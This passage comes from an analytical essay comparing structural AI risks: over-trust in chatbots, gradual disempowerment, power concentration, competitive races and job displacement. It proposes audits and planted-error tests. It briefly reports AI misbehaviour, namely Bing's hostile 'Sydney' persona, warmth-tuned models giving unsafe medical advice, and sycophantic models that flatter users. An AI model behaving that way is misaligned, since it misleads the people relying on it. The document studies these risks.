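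The rest of the argument is more open to doubt. If all the copies shared a design flaw, majority voting would preserve it. A goal written today might be ambiguous in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping AI systems that could work out what the founders would have wanted, but those systems would have to judge situations unlike any in their testing. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would also need an annual risk of collapse below about seven in ten million, which nobody could verify in advance. The argument makes extremely long lock-in seem technically possible if people can build AGI that reliably does what its makers want, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to gain the necessary power.

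Over-trust might help a regime gain or keep that power. A government that controlled the chatbots people consulted could change overnight how those chatbots answered questions about a disputed election, and each person would see the new answer in private. Lysenko's fall suggests that the government would have to do this almost everywhere for the change to last, because people could compare the answers as long as another country had independent sources. An accidental error shared by many chatbots is less likely to last, because nobody has a reason to defend it once people notice it.

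Decisions could also become permanent through a deal that nobody can cancel. Two nuclear powers might each let an AI system decide when to retaliate, and give up the ability to switch it off so that the other side takes the threat seriously. If both systems misjudged what counts as an attack, neither government could intervene.

Governments are more likely to become dependent on AI gradually, and they can usually reverse that. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* notes that a government that buys an AI model also gets the developer's rules about what the model may say, and that governments without technical staff tend to keep those rules. Changing supplier may be slow and expensive, but a determined government can still do it because some developers publish models that others can run and alter themselves. A general loss of human influence over institutions would be harder to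 reverse.

### Audits and planted errors

Charlotin's database can't show how common AI errors are, because nobody knows how many court orders involved AI or how many errors went unnoticed. An audit could estimate both. Auditors would pick final orders at random, look up every citation and ask the staff how they had used AI. If one order in 1,000 relied on an invented case, checking 3,000 orders would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. They should also check some orders from before 2022, because judges also made mistakes before chatbots.

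Ministries and armed forces could audit their own decisions in the same way, starting with emergency plans and drug approvals. They would need to record what officials asked, what the chatbot answered and who checked the answer. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends keeping decision records. Auditors could use these records to give officials the same file without the chatbot's answer and see whether they decide differently.

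Planting errors would test the checks. Suppose a clerk and a reviewer each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If both use the same AI tool to check citations, they might miss the same errors, and as many as 20% could get past both. Testing the clerk and the reviewer separately would not show whether they miss the same errors, so organisers should plant each error at the start, see whether it reaches the final draft, and remove any that do before anyone signs it. The planted errors should include real studies with misreported results as well as invented studies.

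No experiment can show whether a catastrophe would be permanent, but institutions can test whether they can resume making decisions they have handed to an AI system. A ministry could withdraw the system without warning and measure how long its staff need before they can make those decisions themselves.

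## How it compares with other structural risks from AI

Over-trust is one of several ways AI could damage a society without a malicious user or a broken machine. Another is dependence, since a ministry that can no longer make its own decisions has a problem even if its AI system is always right. Anyone deciding where to spend money or effort has to compare over-trust with these other risks.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

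In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that most people discussing AI risks sorted them into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, which covers the ways technology changes people's situation and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

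One of their examples is the First World War. Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced countries to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped start and widen the war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cut their unit, and more skilled engineers would have faced the same pressure.

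A chatbot giving a doctor the wrong dose is an accident, and a government making a company change its chatbot's answers about an election is misuse. Structural causes include the reasons so many people came to rely on the same chatbot, and the reasons a hospital dismissed the pharmacists who would have noticed the wrong dose. A real case may involve all three, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Engineers can fix the chatbot and courts can punish the government, but neither remedy changes the hospital's reasons for cutting staff.

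### How people could lose their influence

Gradual disempowerment is the structural risk closest to epistemic degradation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests it may matter more that these systems can't function without people. Employers pay workers because they need them, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, institutions could stop serving people without anyone deciding that they should.

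People get most of their money through work. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly make what people want. If AI replaced workers, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to please them. A company that required human approval for every decision might lose to a faster rival.

This could happen while people grew richer. Suppose an economy's income is 100 and people receive all of it. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but people's share falls to 20%. They have 200, twice as much as before, but their spending directs only a fifth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If people's share fell to 2%, they would have only 20 and might be bidding against AI companies for land and energy. If they struggled to meet basic needs even though the economy was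 rich, that would be absolute disempowerment.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails, which roughly limits how harmful an ideology can become. That limit could vanish if AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most cultural content. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early, mostly harmless case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data. People later found that a few lines of prompting could bring out a similar character in Meta's Llama 3.1.

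Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could reduce all these needs and help the police stop protests before they start. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, so these two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still needed its people as workers and soldiers, and AI could remove those needs too.

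The three changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would starve, but people would rely on a state that no longer needed their support.

### Why accurate beliefs may not prevent it

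People could understand all this and still lose their influence. Suppose ten companies can each gain 5 by replacing their managers with AI. Each time one does, every company loses 1, including the one that automated, because people in general have less control over the economy. A company therefore gains 4 by automating, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each gains 5, loses 10 and ends up 5 worse off than if none had.

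The result would be the same even if every manager knew these figures and had checked them with a chatbot that never made mistakes, because the companies need an enforceable agreement, which knowledge alone doesn't provide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives of this kind can lead to catastrophe even if no AI system tries to seize power. Poor judgement would still make things worse, since rivals who can't agree on the facts will find it harder to negotiate.

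Over-trust could also be an early stage of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams adopt their assistants' judgements, and the teams win because they are faster, much of the economy's work could come to reflect values that hardly anyone holds.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

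Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that everybody would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that people own the companies and machines. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all the income would go to them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Most people might lose influence, but the owners, company heads and political leaders would keep theirs, so concentrated power is more likely. If AI does what people want, those leaders could also ask it for honest warnings.

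Davidson guesses that, if researchers solve the technical problem of getting AI to do what people want, disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. Davidson also challenges anyone who thinks that nobody will keep control to explain how a few dozen very powerful people with excellent advice would lose it.

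Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Politicians might likewise end up signing whatever AI systems put in front of them. Another commenter objected that British kings did notice they were losing power, since one was executed and another deposed. This history suggests that people notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it, though they may still lose.

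Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system with good motives might govern better. Kulveit thinks this depends on whom the system serves. An AI system that loyally served a government department could leave both the minister and the public with nothing to decide. If everyone lived well, whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. People who think humanity should direct its own future would consider it a loss even if the AI system governed well.

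Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that increases the danger but none that slows its growth, such as protest or a change in public attitudes. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

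This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that competitors would displace those who resist, and that growing economic power would help companies win over governments and the public. Nobody has measured whether resistance or these pressures would be stronger. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI may itself cause major social conflict, which could stop the slide or do great damage.

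Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that people will understand the problem better once it has begun. He then tries to make the best case against his own view, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering models that give unwelcome warnings, and eventually even the companies' owners have no truthful adviser. Epistemic degradation could in this way remove the safeguard he relies on most, which is that powerful people would know what was coming. He finds this case more convincing than he expected, but still doubts that honest models would do so badly in the market.

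### Power, competition and jobs

Extreme concentration of power differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody remains in charge. Bales describes how a few people, companies or countries with the best AI could use their advantage to gain still more, while automated armies and surveillance protected them from everyone else.

The high cost of developing AI already favours a few companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. However, a company with a large market share still has to obey courts and can lose its customers, so these costs are weak evidence that anyone could gain permanent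 control of a country.

Competition can be dangerous even if nobody wins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a country that fears AI will help a rival find its hidden nuclear submarines. If the country expects to lose its ability to retaliate, it may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system controls a weapon. A government can impose the same safety rules on every company in its country, but no authority can impose them on every country. Countries have sometimes agreed on shared rules, as in the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

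Competition could also make chatbots less truthful. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. If users prefer warm chatbots, a company may win customers with training that makes its chatbot less reliable, and those tests won't detect the change.

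Economic displacement happens when AI takes over people's work and leaves them with lower wages or no job. Bales points out that AI could also raise demand for the remaining work and create new tasks, as computers created the need for IT support. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and report no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Healthy wages may not be a reliable sign of safety, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages first rise as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete.

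### The five risks side by side

The table compares epistemic degradation with the other four risks. The entries for speed and ease of reversal are judgements, because nobody has measured either.

| | Epistemic degradation | Gradual disempowerment | Extreme concentration of power | Competitive pressure | Economic displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | People over-trust shared sources and lose the ability to check them | Institutions no longer need people and stop serving them | A few people control AI that replaces everyone else's cooperation | Rivals take risks that each would rather avoid | AI does people's work more cheaply |
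| Route to permanence | An error leads to an irreversible act, or a regime protects it | People lose every realistic way to regain influence | Rulers no longer need anyone who could remove them | War, or the release of an uncontrollable system | Only through lost political influence |
| Speed | Years or decades, but an error can do its harm in days | Probably decades | Days for a coup, otherwise years or decades | Years to build up, minutes or days in a crisis | Years |
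| Present evidence | Good for over-trust, weak for whole societies | Mostly theory | Good for market power, weak for permanent rule | Good for weaker safety, weak for war | Early signs in some jobs |
| Dependence on more capable AI | Low | Very high | High | Low | Low for some jobs, high for most |
| Ease of reversal | Fairly easy until skills and rival sources disappear | Hard once institutions can manage without people | Very hard once rulers control the armed forces | Easy if rivals agree, but agreement is hard | Moderate, through taxes, payments and retraining |
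| Effect on the other risks | Makes them harder to recognise and agree on | Removes people's power to respond | Lets rulers shape beliefs and block reforms | Speeds up automation and weakens testing | Weakens workers' bargaining power |

Economic displacement would not be permanent by itself, because a later government could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs. It would become permanent only if people lost the influence to demand these measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces this path from capable AI to displaced workers and then to a loss of autonomy. The harm from competition would also become permanent only if competition caused something else, such as a nuclear war.

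Sienicki and Sienicki's criterion for gradual disempowerment is that people permanently lack any realistic way to restore their influence, even if they can still vote and hold office. Concentrated power could last because loyal AI systems would replace soldiers and officials who might disobey. Epistemic degradation becomes permanent only if errors go uncorrected for long enough, for example until a false belief leads to an irreversible act.

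Gradual disempowerment is probably the slowest of the five risks because it has to pass through many institutions, though faster AI progress could speed it up. Seizing power can take days, but building up overwhelming economic power takes much longer. An arms race develops over years, but leaders then have only minutes to decide in a crisis. Employers can replace workers as soon as they reorganise the work. A society's skills probably also decline over years, but a shared mistake about a new virus can matter within days.

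The evidence is best for the early stages of each risk. Experiments show that people follow wrong advice from chatbots, the Uber case shows competition overriding a safety measure, and a few companies dominate the chatbot market. There is much less evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. Labour's share of US output has been stable for over a century, which is one reason to think disempowerment hasn't gone far in the economy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) disagrees, at least about culture, arguing that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But the work it cites for this dates from 2014, and its claim goes well beyond what Simon and Altay found when they looked back at the 2024 elections.

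Epistemic degradation and competition depend least on further advances in AI. Today's chatbots are already good enough for people to over-trust, and countries will race if they merely believe that AI will give their rivals an advantage. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role. A dictator with AI soldiers needs less capable AI, but it must still be able to do what soldiers and police do now. Employers can already automate some tasks, but mass unemployment would require much more capable systems.

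These risks become harder to reverse as the people and institutions needed to reverse them disappear. A hospital can go back to independent checks as long as its staff still know how to do them. People who have lost their jobs can retrain or live on public support as long as they still have political influence. When institutions can manage without people, or a ruler controls automated forces, the public has little to bargain with. Countries could end an AI race in a day by signing an agreement, but only if each trusted the others to keep it.

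Competition has perhaps the widest effect on the other risks, because it gives companies a reason to automate early, test less and please their users. Displacement takes away workers' ability to strike and reduces their importance as taxpayers, which makes disempowerment and concentrated power more likely. Powerful rulers could control what chatbots say. Epistemic degradation and disempowerment both weaken a society's response to danger, the first because people may not see the danger and the second because they may see it clearly but be unable to act.

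### How experts and official bodies rank them

Surveys of experts rarely use these five categories, so their wording matters. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was:

- 86% for AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes;
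- 79% for the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion;
- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations;
- 71% for AI worsening economic inequality.

Researchers were most concerned about problems with information, but both questions on that topic were about falsehood or manipulation, and neither covered a well-meaning chatbot that people trust too much. Researchers also rated how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Someone could be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are common, and about a permanent dictatorship because it would be terrible, even if unlikely.

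Respondents to the same survey estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. These figures can't be divided between the five risks, because a respondent might have been thinking of a machine takeover, gradual disempowerment or something else. In the more recent survey, 272 experts answered questions about separate risks, but the categories overlap too much to rank these five.

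Bengio and colleagues indicate how strong the evidence is but don't rank the risks. They list two systemic risks: effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They report that early evidence suggests relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. They also consider whether these effects on individuals could add up until people can no longer oversee AI in critical sectors or society crosses some threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and say that nobody yet has the methods to detect or measure such effects.

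That caution deserves some weight because the report's writing group included people who take gradual risks very seriously, among them Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. The group also included Davidson and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of different parts of the case. The report has no separate section on concentration of power because the team narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable AI, not because they judged the risk to be small.

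### What the rules on manipulation leave out

Official and company rules cover deliberate persuasion more than misplaced trust. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four severe risks that companies must assess if they sign its safety chapter. One is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Over-trust isn't one of the four, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could decide to include it.

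Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, to cover models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had tracked it as a severe risk. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

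None of these rules on manipulation covers a ministry chatbot that mistakenly gives a million people the same wrong dose of a drug. The error isn't meant to change anyone's mind, and no one is misusing the chatbot, so it could pass every test for manipulation.

Other rules come closer to addressing misplaced trust. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so these requirements may not protect a doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot a question. OpenAI instructs its models to express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy. That should reduce over-trust, but it doesn't show how often users believe the remaining errors.

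Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too heavily on AI. A regulator could require these in hospitals and emergency services without deciding whether anyone intended to mislead. But people often use AI because it saves them effort, so they may resent a rule that makes them work without it.

### Does epistemic degradation deserve priority?

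Epistemic degradation impairs the response to every other danger, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Some people would rank it first for this reason, but many other problems also weaken a society's response. These include corruption, poverty, bad schools and, in Bales's account, inequality and constant emergencies.

Supporters of other causes can make the same argument. *Memetic Capture* calls culture the entry point for disempowerment, because people's values shape politics, politics shapes economic rules, and those rules determine how quickly AI spreads and changes culture again. Since these steps form a circle, someone could argue just as well that the economy or the state should come first.

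A more useful question is which step most limits the response to a particular danger. Suppose a government can deal with an arms race only if it recognises the danger (a 90% chance), then reaches an agreement with its rivals (30%), then carries it out (80%). It would succeed about 22% of the time. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 24%, while doubling the chance of agreement would raise it to 43%. With a new virus, recognition might be the weakest step, in which case better judgement would help most. Better judgement may also make agreement easier, which this example leaves out.

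It also matters how much risk a programme removes for its cost. If all the dangers together carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, a programme that improves judgement enough to cut each of them by 1% would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk. A hotline between nuclear powers that cut a 1% risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth would remove 0.2 percentage points. If both cost the same, the hotline would be the better choice, even though it does nothing about the other dangers.

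Epistemic degradation could justify early attention because it might go unnoticed until an emergency, when it would be too late to retrain people. Governments measure unemployment every month and try to count their rivals' missiles, but hardly anyone tests whether doctors or officials can still recognise a chatbot's mistakes. Testing this now would cost little compared with most measures against the other four risks, and the results would show whether epistemic degradation deserves more attention.
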